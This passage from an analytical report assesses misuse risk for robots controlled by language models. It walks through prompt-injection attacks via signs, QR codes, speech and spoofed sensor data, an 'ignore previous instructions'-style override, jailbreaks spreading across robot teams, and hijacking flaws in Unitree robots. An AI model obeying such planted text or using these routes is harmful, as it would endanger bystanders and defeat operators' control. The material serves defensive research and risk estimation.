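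Chepuri and Srivastava describe a hospital robot delivering medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101. On the way, the robot reads a notice saying that the station is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The pharmacist would gain nothing by posting a false notice, having chosen the destination, and a nurse who can open the compartment could take the medicine directly. A visitor can do neither, but could use the notice to divert the drugs without needing a jailbreak.

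A home humanoid may be able to unlock the front door from the inside. If it obeyed a stranger shouting through the letterbox, the stranger would have help inside the house. A child could use it to reach things that normally only an adult can, including the medicine cabinet and the stove. A remote operator who already moves the robot's arms would gain almost nothing by giving it instructions. An abusive partner who lives in the house can cause harm in many ways without the robot, but could use it to watch or follow someone at home while the partner is away.

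Manufacturers can use the test to decide which channels to evaluate first. A study in which the attacker types into the owner's console may find a high attack success rate for someone with little to gain from an attack, while the robot's response to a sign put up by a visitor goes untested.

### Instructions that arrive through the sensors

UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes a study in which misleading text on signs and other objects could hijack the decisions of autonomous systems. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) compared several sensory channels on a simulated wheeled robot. The robot received text from an object's label and drove to zone A or zone B. Each attack label named zone A first, followed by text meant to redirect the robot to zone B. This text either openly told the model to ignore its instructions or imitated the formatting of trusted text in one of two ways. Every model received each label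 100 times.

| Model | Open override | Imitation 1 | Imitation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n (about 4B) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The number before "B" gives the model's size in billions of learned numbers. Size did not predict resistance, since the 70B model did worse than two much smaller ones. Dorzhiev suspects that safety training taught those two to recognise phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" but not other wordings with the same purpose. However, the experiment included only one model of most sizes, and the models also differed in their training.

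Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs per attack, because the attack on DeepSeek had a success rate of 100% after five runs but 61% after 100. But each column tests a single label at temperature zero, so testing a hundred different labels would have been more informative. The 61% also counts as failures 15 runs in which DeepSeek answered too late. The attack succeeded in 72% of the 85 runs where it answered in time.

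A larger problem with interpreting these rates is that the robot also got its legitimate task from the label, so whoever wrote the label was already giving the orders. A label that mentioned only zone B would probably have sent the robot there without any attack. The rates measure how the models handled a contradiction within one source, not how often they would follow a sign over a user who had asked for something else.

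Spoken versions of the three attacks succeeded against DeepSeek in 89 of 90 runs. The speech recognition software transcribed one attack with a word error rate of 92%, yet the model still complied with the intended request in 29 of 30 runs. Background noise or a poor microphone may therefore give little protection.

In the third channel, an attacker inside the robot's network supplied false readings from its laser distance sensor. Software turned the readings into a written description of the surroundings and put it in the system prompt. In all 90 runs, the robot turned or stopped as the attacker intended. Dorzhiev acknowledges that the same intruder could produce the same movements by sending commands straight to the motors. False readings make the attack harder to detect, because the robot's logs would show a sensible reaction to an obstacle.

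Dorzhiev also built a filter that blocked every known attack and none of 20 harmless commands. Disguised attacks got past it in 58 of 570 trials, and all 58 used one of two wordings out of the 19 tested. One of the filter's rules blocks any message that names both zones, which would also stop an ordinary request to carry something from zone A to zone B. The 20 harmless commands each named only one zone, so the test couldn't detect this problem.

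These models are small or well behind the leading ones, and no physical robot was used. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports a demonstration that partly fills this gap. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 used a real Go2 with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 planners, reaching the models only through the robot's ordinary camera and microphone. A QR code contained an instruction to run up to a person and jump, and the robot's behaviour changed markedly after it read the code. Speech near the robot could also make it act more aggressively. Antipov gives no success rates, so the demonstration is best treated as proof that the attack is possible.

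BT6 also describes cases in which the planted text makes the robot ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands from its real operator. This is worse than a single bad action because the operator may not be able to stop this behavior by talking to the robot. A sign can also keep working long after the person who put it up has left. Ma and colleagues warn that attacks on a robot's surroundings can remain effective across models and software updates.

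### From one robot to the rest of the team

Robots that work together may exchange messages in ordinary language, which can let an attacker who speaks to one robot reach the others. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated teams that patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital or escorted dangerous cargo. The attacker spoke to only one robot in each team. Of 832 unsafe events, that robot directly triggered 320, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the remaining 512 (61.5%).

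GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, had a perfect score for resisting harmful instructions before the researchers tried the spreading attack on it. In the warehouse, it then scored 0.77 out of 1 for "obedience" and 0.62 for "infectiousness". Obedience is the share of accepted instructions that the first robot carried out, so it excludes instructions it refused. Infectiousness gives more weight to harm that spread through several robots, so 0.62 doesn't mean that 62% of the team misbehaved. The results show that a good refusal score for each robot is weak evidence of how the team will behave.

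In the cargo scenario, only one robot in the team was allowed to handle the cargo. The attacker couldn't speak to that robot, but messages from its teammates could still lead it to act. So when a manufacturer tests for added capability by asking what a bystander could gain from talking to a cleaning robot, it has to include whatever other robots will do at the cleaning robot's request.

Harm can also spread between robots without any conversation. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* describes demonstrations at the GEEKCon security event in Shanghai in which hijacked robots passed the attack on to others. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum could be enough to control others in the same cloud region. SharkNinja has since fixed the problem.

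### Flaws in robots on sale

In September 2025, two security researchers disclosed UniPwn, a flaw that let attackers within Bluetooth range take full control of the computers in Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum reports that the researchers contacted Unitree in May and published after the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

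*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, December 2025) describes a demonstration by the security company Darknavy on a Unitree humanoid. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at a reporter on the hacker's command, swinging its fist.

According to Qu, in *Skynet Starter Kit*, Darknavy also found that a single spoken or typed sentence could jailbreak the language model agent on a Unitree humanoid and lead to full control of its computer. Combined with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, this gave the researchers a route to any Unitree robot connected to the internet. A bystander who knew the right sentence could therefore gain the same access as a network intruder, far beyond the functions that the model is supposed to call. A jailbreak test that counts only harmful movements would not detect that access.

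Laflamme's *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026) disclosed two more flaws that gave control of the Go2, one of which required no authentication. In August 2026, Laflamme published another in the G1 EDU, the version for developers. A nearby attacker could exploit it over Bluetooth without a password or a paired device. The Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE's record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), classes it as missing authentication for a critical function. Unitree had fixed a related cloud flaw in July, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). An update on September 1 reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, though Laflamme hasn't checked that it does.

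Unitree appears often in these reports partly because researchers can afford its robots, the robot security specialist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum. Other makers have similar problems. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces, could steer it without logging in, and that INCIBE knew of no fix. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (October 2026) reported that a researcher had found the fleet open to remote takeover and could also access 13 million conversations.

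A public database of robot flaws, launched in December 2026, contains 255 robot-specific records. Of these, 167 describe flaws that someone could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 have a confirmed fix. The database counts only disclosed flaws, so it can't show what share of robots in use are vulnerable.

A robot's benign pass rate and its resistance to RoboPAIR are both unlikely to reveal an open Bluetooth connection. An intruder could use that connection to make the robot attack someone, even if it had scored perfectly on both measures.

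### Checking who is speaking and what they may ask for

The Unitree robots in these reports rely on device and account checks, which have often been weak. The Bluetooth check that UniPwn defeated used encryption keys built into the software, so anyone who knew them could pass as an authorised user. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer quoted by Qiao, says manufacturers often leave remote login and low-level control switched on because these features make development easier. Carmakers usually turn such features off before selling a car. None of the reports describes a robot that checks who is speaking before acting on a spoken instruction.

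Speaker recognition could check whether an instruction comes from the robot's owner by comparing the voice with stored samples. This would stop many casual attempts by strangers, but a recording or synthetic copy of the owner's voice might pass the check. It also can't stop harmful instructions from an owner who is malicious or has been deceived.

A robot can't safely ignore everyone it doesn't recognise. A stranger who shouts "stop, there's a child behind you" should be able to stop it. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) shows that attackers can exploit this by using short phrases that sound like safety warnings to halt or disrupt robots without a jailbreak. The researchers tested seven defences based on prompt wording and found that they involved a trade-off. In most places it is probably better to accept some false alarms than to build a robot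 that ignores strangers' warnings, although a robot that stops while carrying urgent medicine can also cause harm.

Roles and permissions limit what each recognised person can ask the robot to do. A guest might be allowed to ask it to fetch a glass of water but not to ask it to open the front door. Software outside the language model has to enforce these limits, because otherwise an attacker can tell the model that they are the owner. Permissions work best for functions that are dangerous in most situations, but work badly for ordinary functions such as "walk forward", which a guest may need too.

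Another remedy ranks instructions by their source. A developer can tell the model to prioritize the system prompt over the user and the user over text on signs. However, the model may not comply, and Dorzhiev's false sensor readings entered through the system prompt. Chepuri and Srivastava instead label every piece of information with its source, such as the operator, the camera or the robot's memory. Rules outside the model then determine which sources may change which part of a task. A trusted sensor may update the robot's position, but only an authenticated operator or supervisor may change the destination.

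Under those rules, the notice about Station 103 can't redirect the medicine. But if the notice is genuine, a robot that follows its original orders will take the medicine to a closed station. The label records only where the information came from, not whether it is true. The sensible response is to ask the pharmacy, which takes time and requires someone to answer.

A physical key is harder to bypass by talking to the robot. The robot might refuse to lift heavy loads or enter a restricted ward until someone turns a key or presses a button on its body, and a hospital could require two people to approve the riskiest jobs. However, people lose keys, lend them and leave them in the lock. A key that only sends a message to the robot's computer also offers no protection once an intruder controls that computer. For the same reason, an emergency stop should cut power to the motors directly. In the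 Darknavy demonstration, the robot's ordinary controller had already stopped working when it was needed.

Some functions don't need to be available to any speaker, such as the Go2's switch for obstacle avoidance, which Robey and colleagues turned off by voice. According to Antipov, BT6 also found a skill called "attack_people()" in the Go2's software. Cooperative users lose almost nothing if the model can't call such functions, and no jailbreak can restore them unless it also gives access to the underlying computer, as Darknavy's did. This approach is less useful for vision-language-action models, where the limits have to go into the controller that moves the joints.

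## How often people try to make robots do harm

Most people who can talk to a robot will never try to make it harm anyone. The hostile share is the fraction of sessions in which someone does try. A session starts when a person or group begins giving the robot instructions and ends when they stop.

Nobody appears to have directly measured and published how often people try to make language-model-controlled robots do harm. The nearest evidence is about people mistreating robots, what people say to chatbots and talking robots, and a few cases of people using a robot against someone else.

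### Attacks on robots in public

Nishiwaki and colleagues study "robot abuse", which includes persistently blocking a robot's path, pushing or pulling it, and verbally abusing it. In one shopping centre, children insulted a robot in a hallway, repeatedly got in its way and sometimes kicked and punched it. Over 13 days, researchers obtained usable interviews with 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused it. Most had been curious about its reactions or had enjoyed the abuse. The 23 include only children who were interviewed, and calculating a rate of abuse would also require knowing how many children passed the robot.

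Adults do this too, according to the review of earlier work in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024). In the experiment reported in *Too good to be true* (2024), a robot offered free gifts to people who didn't know they were in a study. Several young adults stole from the robot or handled it roughly, and some laughed and carried on when it asked them to stop. Nobody stole from a human in the same role or handled them roughly.

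The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd pounding a delivery robot in Los Angeles and a man trying to throw one off a bridge in Miami. These are anecdotes, with no count of the trips completed without trouble.

Incident counts can also overstate how many people are hostile, because one person can be responsible for many incidents. The San Francisco District Attorney charged one man with 17 counts of vandalism against Waymo's driverless cars over three days in June 2024.

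More importantly, these people attacked the robot, whereas the hostile share concerns people who want the robot to harm something or someone else. A man who kicks a delivery robot may not want it to hit a pedestrian, and a burglar who wants a household robot to unlock the door has good reason not to damage it.

Some attacks on robotaxis are closer to misuse because they exploit the car's caution. In a May 2026 case in the AI Incident Database, attackers didn't need to say anything to a Waymo to keep it in place with a passenger inside. The car reportedly stayed still after a man grabbed its bumper, while the attackers smashed its windows. Remote support declined the passenger's request to move the car.

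### What people say to chatbots and talking robots

Verbal abuse made up from 10% to more than 40% of people's comments to artificial agents in the studies cited by *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018). These figures are old, and they are shares of comments rather than of sessions or users. They also measure insults, and people can insult a machine without asking it to hurt anyone.

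Insults are much easier to detect than harmful intentions. The chatbot in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) compared everything its users said with a list of offensive phrases. Used on a robot, the same method would flag a user who swore at it for dropping a mug but miss a polite request to pour bleach into a fish tank.

AI developers also publish reports on people they have caught misusing their chatbots. These reports help security teams learn what attackers do, but they cover only the misuse that developers detect. The number of accounts a developer bans also depends on its rules and on how hard it looks for violations. Even an accurate rate of chatbot misuse might not apply to robots, because chatbot users are remote and often anonymous, while someone who tells a hospital robot to block a fire exit must speak within earshot of other people. Having witnesses probably deters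 many people, but it can also attract those who want an audience, such as three men in Sacramento who filmed themselves slamming a delivery robot onto the pavement and got nearly 2.5 million views.

*Conversations with Andrea* (Heisler and Becker-Asano, 2025) provides the closest thing to a log of what the public says to a robot run by a language model. The researchers set up Andrea, a seated humanlike robot that used ChatGPT 3.5, in the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Germany for six days in 2023. Software sorted 4,436 of the visitors' requests into clusters, which the researchers grouped into six categories. The largest category, with 1,608 requests, was personal questions, such as the robot's name and age. Others included small talk, questions about the museum and requests to speak another language.

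The researchers didn't look for hostile requests and had no category for them, so some could be among the 914 requests labeled "other". The log also can't be used to calculate the share of sessions that included a hostile request, because the software didn't always start a new conversation when a new visitor sat down. And Andrea could only talk and make small gestures, so a visitor who wanted a robot to hurt someone had little reason to ask.

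Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025), in *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, describe a talking robot that spent three days in a British church. One group of visitors kept steering the robot off topic until it ended the conversation, and one of them then called it "a whore". The observations come from field notes and don't include a count of sessions, but they show that people provoke robots even in a place where visitors usually behave respectfully.

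### Cases of robots used against people

In October 2026, police in Cologne seized a humanoid robot after it touched a 16-year-old girl's buttocks and made thrusting movements towards her. ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026) reports that the suspects (the robot's presumed owner, aged 16, and a 19-year-old companion) were said to have streamed the incident online. Police were investigating whether the movements were preprogrammed or controlled in real time. Either way, people would have used the robot to harass someone, but not by jailbreaking it.

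The known cases of people talking a robot into dangerous behaviour come from researchers and staged demonstrations, such as BT6's at Black Hat. There appears to be no confirmed case of a member of the public talking a robot into injuring someone outside tests, demonstrations and staged videos. The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such attempts are rare, because few people have had access to a capable robot and a failed attempt would seldom make the news. A Cologne police spokesman called the October case "new territory for us", so the police may not yet have a category for recording such incidents.

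Staged videos can't show how often people try to make robots do harm, because their makers can film 50 attempts and publish only the one that worked. Viewers also may not be able to tell whether someone was steering the robot by remote control. In *Can you be my mum?*, Abbo, Desideri and colleagues (2025) report using this kind of deception as a research method. They told 21 students that a small robot called Misty ran on a language model, while a researcher controlled it.

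The students had to talk Misty into breaking its rules, for example by getting it to declare its love for them. Each made nine attempts, for a total of 189. The hostile share was 100% by design, and none of the goals involved physical harm. But the attempts show what people without experience of manipulating language models try first. The students gave reasons or added context in 128 attempts and used role play in 34, as RoboPAIR's prompts often do. An operator who searched logs only for threats and insults would miss many attempts like these.

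### From messages to sessions

The main figures count different things, and none of them counts hostile sessions.

| Figure | What it counts | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Children interviewed after seriously abusing a robot in a shopping centre | Children, over 13 days |
| 17 | Alleged acts of vandalism by one man against Waymo cars | Incidents, over three days |
| 10% to over 40% | Verbal abuse of artificial agents | Comments |
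| 4,436 | Requests to Andrea, hostile or not | Requests, over six days |
| 189 | Attempts by 21 students told to break a robot's rules | Attempts |

Even a good count of hostile messages would leave the share of hostile sessions uncertain. If each session contains n messages and a fraction m of all messages is hostile, then:

m ≤ hostile share ≤ n × m (or 100%, if that is lower)

If 1% of messages are hostile, 1,000 sessions of ten messages each contain 100 hostile messages. If ten people sent them all in one session each, the hostile share of sessions is 1%. If 100 people each made one attempt, it is 10%. The share is therefore closer to the lower limit when attackers persist and closer to the upper limit when they give up after one try.

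The number of hostile sessions per robot-hour or robot-day also depends on how often the robot is used. If one session in 1,000 is hostile, a reception robot with 50 sessions a day will have a hostile session about every 20 days, while a home robot with two sessions a day will have one about every 500 days.

Data on driverless cars show why operators need to record how much people use their robots as well as what goes wrong. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that driverless-car incidents involving injury or property damage in the United States fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025. The distance driven grew about 3.3-fold, so the number of incidents still nearly doubled. Most of these incidents involved road safety rather than hostility, but news reports of attacks on a growing fleet of robots could likewise increase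 even if each robot became less likely to meet a hostile user.

### Curiosity, pranks, grudges and planned crime

People who try to make a robot do harm have very different motives. No study has measured how common each motive is among users of these robots, so the table is a judgement based on the cases above and on how people generally behave.

| Motive | Likely frequency | Persistence | Harm sought |
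|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Most common | Usually a few tries | None, or very little |
| Prank | Fairly common, especially with an audience | Minutes, or longer if people laugh | Embarrassment or damage, sometimes assault |
| Grudge | Uncommon | Weeks or months | Anything from a delay to serious injury |
| Planned crime | Rarest | As long as it seems worthwhile | Theft, spying or serious injury |

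Five of the 28 interviewed museum visitors who had talked to Andrea said they wanted to test its answers. Someone might similarly test a household robot by asking it to throw a knife, expecting it to refuse. Complying would be just as dangerous as if the person meant harm, and the request still counts towards the hostile share if the person is really trying to get the robot to do it.

Pranks can be nearly harmless. ABC7's *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* reports that people in San Francisco climbed on a Waymo while a crowd cheered, and that three of the cars were stuck at one point. The car they climbed on was empty and had no visible damage. The Cologne case shows that an act done for an online audience can also be serious for the victim.

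A person can hold a grudge against robots for a long time without becoming violent. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor in Philadelphia, made a habit of standing in front of delivery robots. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reports that she intends to do it again. People with a grudge against another person are more worrying, because they may want the robot to hurt or spy on that person. An abusive partner at home might have months to find wording that jailbreaks the robot.

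Planned crime is probably the rarest motive because a criminal usually has easier methods than persuading a robot. But a thief who chooses a robot may practise on an offline copy and arrive with a finished prompt. A single figure for the share of sessions that are hostile would hide this difference. If 99 of every 100 hostile sessions come from curious people who give up after one refusal, the total is almost useless for estimating the danger from the remaining one. Operators should estimate a separate share for each motive where they can, though they will often have to guess the motive.

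Motives can also change during a session. Nishiwaki and colleagues write that people may stop in front of a robot out of curiosity and then persistently obstruct it or become violent. They cite earlier research in which abuse became very hard to stop once several children had joined in.

### What an operator could log

An operator needs to count all sessions, including uneventful ones, and record the robot's hours of use and location. For each session, it could record the instructions, the robot's actions, any refusals and whether the user reworded a refused request. It also needs a record of the scene, since "walk forward one metre and sit down" looks harmless in a transcript but could be harmful depending on what is in front of the robot. Where privacy law allows, a code for each user would show whether 17 attacks came from one person or 17 people.

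Reviewers can't read everything, so software would have to flag suspicious sessions. The operator shouldn't simply count the flags, because some will be false and some hostile sessions will have none. A better method is to have people review the flagged sessions and a random sample of the rest. If f is the share of sessions flagged, p₁ the hostile fraction of the flagged sessions and p₀ the hostile fraction of the others, then:

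hostile share = f × p₁ + (1 − f) × p₀

If software flags 1,000 of 100,000 sessions and reviewers judge 200 of those to be hostile, the hostile share of all sessions is at least 0.2%. If the reviewers then find no hostile sessions in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged ones, they can be fairly confident that p₀, the hostile share of unflagged sessions, is below 0.1%, so the total is at most about 0.3%. If they had checked only 300, the upper limit would be about 1.2%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the unflagged sessions, which an operator may be tempted not to review.

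### Errors that more data won't fix

This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise hostile sessions. They will tend to miss the most skilful attackers, whose instructions sound like ordinary chores, and users whom someone else has deceived. An intruder who takes over the robot through Bluetooth may leave no conversation to review. All these cases would make the estimate too low, and the missed sessions would include some of the most dangerous.

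Other errors make the estimate too high. Reviewers may mistake jokes, lines from a television or tests by the company's own staff for real attempts. The robot may also refuse a harmless request by mistake. Visitors to the church mistook a microphone for a button and picked it up or tapped it, which could look like sabotage in a log.

Recording people can change who uses the robot and how they behave. Blair and colleagues decided not to record video, partly because they thought asking for consent would make the interactions unnatural. In homes, an operator might have logs only from households that agreed to share them, and someone who plans to use a robot to stalk a partner is unlikely to agree.

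Even an accurate estimate can quickly become out of date. When Microsoft released its chatbot Tay in 2016, so many people sent it abuse that it was producing racist and sexist messages within 16 hours. If someone posts a working jailbreak for a popular robot, the hostile share could rise just as fast, as people who had never thought of attacking the robot try the prompt. The share therefore depends partly on how vulnerable the robot is, and an estimate from a year when no jailbreak was circulating could be far too low for the week after one appears.

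## Combining benign and hostile use into one estimate of risk

An operator who has estimated the hostile share can combine it with the robot's results on cooperative and hostile instructions. The calculation uses three numbers:

- q is the hostile share of sessions.
- b is the probability that a cooperative session ends in harm.
- a is the probability that a hostile session ends in harm.

Harm per session = (1 − q)b + qa

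The first term is the harm from cooperative sessions, and the second is the harm from hostile ones. The formula follows from the rules of probability because every session is either cooperative or hostile.

All three numbers must refer to sessions, and "harm" must mean the same thing in b and a. Benign tests usually give a harm rate per instruction, so the operator has to convert it to a rate per session. If a session contains n instructions and each independently causes harm with probability h, then b = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, which is close to nh when nh is small. A robot that causes harm on 0.01% of instructions and receives ten per session has a b of about 0.1%. Using 0.01% as b would understate the risk of accidents by a factor of about ten.

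### A million sessions

Suppose b and q are both 0.1%, an invented figure, and a is 92.3%, RoboPAIR's success rate against an unguarded GPT-4o planner in simulation. The table shows how many of a million sessions would end in harm with these values, and how many would if the manufacturer made accidents ten times rarer or added a guardrail that cut a to 2.5%.

| Robot | Harmful cooperative sessions | Harmful hostile sessions | Total | Harm per session |
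|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 999 | 923 | 1,922 | 0.19% |
| Ten times fewer accidents | 100 | 923 | 1,023 | 0.10% |
| Guardrail | 999 | 25 | 1,024 | 0.10% |
| Both | 100 | 25 | 125 | 0.01% |

Only one session in 1,000 is hostile, but these sessions account for 48% of the harm. Raising the benign pass rate per session from 99.9% to 99.99% would therefore cut total harm by less than half. Even a robot that never had an accident would cause harm in 0.09% of sessions, because raising the benign pass rate, b, doesn't reduce the harm from hostile sessions, qa.

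Hostile sessions and accidents contribute equally to the risk when q = b/(a + b). For the original robot, this happens when one session in 924 is hostile. If accidents become ten times rarer, the figure falls to one in 9,231, so even a tiny share of hostile sessions can account for most of the risk from a robot that is very safe in ordinary use. With the guardrail and the original accident rate, the figure is one in 26.

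The 2.5% comes from tests of RoboGuard in which the attacker could see its verdicts. Wang and colleagues measured 23.9% for the same guardrail in a simulated household, which would mean 239 harmful hostile sessions per million instead of 25. A guardrail can also change b by preventing accidents or by stopping a robot at a bad moment, such as when it is holding a hot pan over someone's lap.

A larger problem is that 92.3% is the success rate of one automated attack, not a rate per hostile session. A curious visitor may make one direct request and give up, and the same planner obeyed only 1.3% of direct requests. A determined attacker may keep trying for an hour. To estimate a, the operator would need to know what hostile people do in a typical session, and nobody has published that.

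### Severity

The calculation so far treats a broken mug and a broken hip as equal. To include severity, let D₁ be the average damage in a harmful cooperative session and D₂ the average damage in a harmful hostile one:

Expected damage per session = (1 − q)bD₁ + qaD₂

An attacker can do more damage than an accident because they can choose the most valuable object in the room, while the damage in an accident depends on what the robot is holding or standing next to. Suppose accidents cost $50 on average and hostile harms cost $5,000. With the guardrail in place, hostile sessions would cause about 2% of the harmful incidents but 71% of the damage, or $125,000 out of roughly $175,000 per million sessions.

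Attackers can also choose small harms. If every hostile session were a prank and the successful ones did $20 of damage on average, hostile sessions would cause nearly half of the original robot's harmful incidents but only 27% of its damage.

Average damage is hard to estimate when a few incidents cause most of it. If one in 1,000 harms from hostile use cost $10 million, it would add $10,000 to the average cost per harm, and a test with 35 attacks would almost certainly miss it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that damage per attack probably follows this pattern. They suggest modelling the extreme cases separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage will exceed a certain amount.

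Dollars are also a poor measure of injury or stalking. An operator can instead apply the original formula separately to each kind of harm, using values of b and a specific to that harm.

### One jailbreak, 10,000 robots

Suppose a company has 10,000 robots with the guardrail, and each has 20 sessions a day. The formula predicts about 205 harmful sessions a day, of which 200 are accidents and five are successful attacks. If the failures were independent, the daily total would nearly always be between about 175 and 235.

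Suppose someone then posts a prompt that gets past the guardrail. The attack success rate a returns to 92.3%, and the hostile share q rises from 0.1% to 1% as more people try the prompt. Successful attacks rise from five a day to 1,846. The harm from hostile sessions is about 370 times as great, because the hostile share is ten times as high and each attempt is 37 times as likely to work.

Unlike 10,000 human porters, robots that run the same model with the same system prompt might all start obeying the same harmful sentence on the same day. The company would then have no unaffected robots to fall back on. Accidents can be correlated too, for instance after a faulty update.

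Multiplying yearly averages understates the risk. If the prompt works for ten days before the company blocks it, q averages about 0.125% over the year and a averages about 5%. Their product is 62 harmful hostile sessions per million. The true figure is 277, because the days with many attempts are also the days when attempts work.

### Cox's criticism of multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

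Security planners have long used a similar calculation:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting damage. For a robot, these correspond to q, a and D₂. CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes a 2006 method, based on the product of these three quantities, for infrastructure owners. According to Riedman's *New risk assessment model* (2026), the formula remains standard in security and emergency management.

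In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate yearly harm by multiplying the number of attacks per year by their probability of success and the harm per success, then adding up the results across kinds of attack. They also subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. This makes sense for robots too, since a jailbreak may add little to what an attacker could already do.

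Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that the product can mislead people deciding how to protect infrastructure from terrorists, in part because it ignores correlations between the three factors, such as the one between q and a in the ten-day jailbreak. Cox also argues that the inputs are subjective and ambiguous, that risks calculated this way can't simply be added together, and that the scores don't show how best to divide a budget among defences. Cox's most basic objection is to assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents. Cox would instead model how they pursue their goals. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the attacker with the least attractive options.

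*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an invented example of how past data can point to the wrong defence.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B works about twice as often as attack A for both groups, but A looks more dangerous in the bottom row because elite attackers have preferred it. A defender who sees only that row will protect against A. If the defender blocks A, the elite attackers may move to B and succeed more often than before. A robot company could make the same mistake with its own logs, where spoken jailbreaks might have a higher success rate than those using signs only because skilled attackers have not yet used signs.

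Attackers may also respond to the risk estimate. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker learns what the defender's experts have ranked as most likely and avoids it, which makes the ranking wrong.

Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, show mathematically that a stronger defence can either reduce an attacker's effort, because attacking has become less worthwhile, or increase it, because the attacker tries to make up for the lower chance of success. On a robot with the guardrail, some people would give up after a refusal, which might lower the hostile share in later months. Others would keep trying. If each try had an independent 2.5% chance of success, a session of ten tries would have a 22% chance of at least one success.

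### Replies, and how far the criticism applies to robots

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defend the use of probabilities to assess terrorism risk, pointing out that probabilistic risk analysis has been a major tool for more than 30 years. They consider expected loss a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argue that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the subject is terrorism, floods or engineering failures.

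Ezell also objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that small invented examples don't show that the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that a single counterexample, however small, disproves a general claim. Both sides have a point about the examples, because they prove that the product can fail but don't show how often it does.

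The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a position between the two. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a good way to break down risk, but judged their product inadequate for calculating terrorism risk. Analysts could in principle handle correlations with conditional probabilities. For the ten-day jailbreak, this means averaging *a* over hostile sessions instead of over days, which gives 22% and the correct total. The committee saw no equally simple way to represent feedback, where a choice that changes one factor also changes the others.

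The formula (1 − q)b + qa is exact as a description of a robot's sessions last year. It becomes an unreliable forecast of next year's harm if the company adds a guardrail or gives the robot a new ability but still uses the old q and a. The error is probably small for curious visitors, who rarely study the defences, and large for planned crime.

The committee also advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk, whereas *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis* (Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy, 2007) had proposed a general formula for both. Adding accidents and attacks for one robot is easier to justify than adding hurricanes and bioterrorism, because both cause similar kinds of injuries and breakages. But thousands of trials can support an estimate of b, while q may be a guess, and a reader who gets only the sum can't tell how much of it is guesswork.

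Reporting both terms side by side avoids this, as long as the company rounds them sensibly. The committee criticised a presentation of hypothetical security improvements for reporting a "31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability" when a 20% error in the underlying scores could have reversed the result.

Accidents and attacks may also call for different spending. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found that a defender should concentrate money where it does the most good when facing chance events, but spread it to protect the most vulnerable sites when facing a strategic opponent. A robot maker could reasonably fix the most common accident first, but perfecting the defence against spoken jailbreaks may achieve little if attackers can still use a printed sign.

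### Ranges and types of attacker

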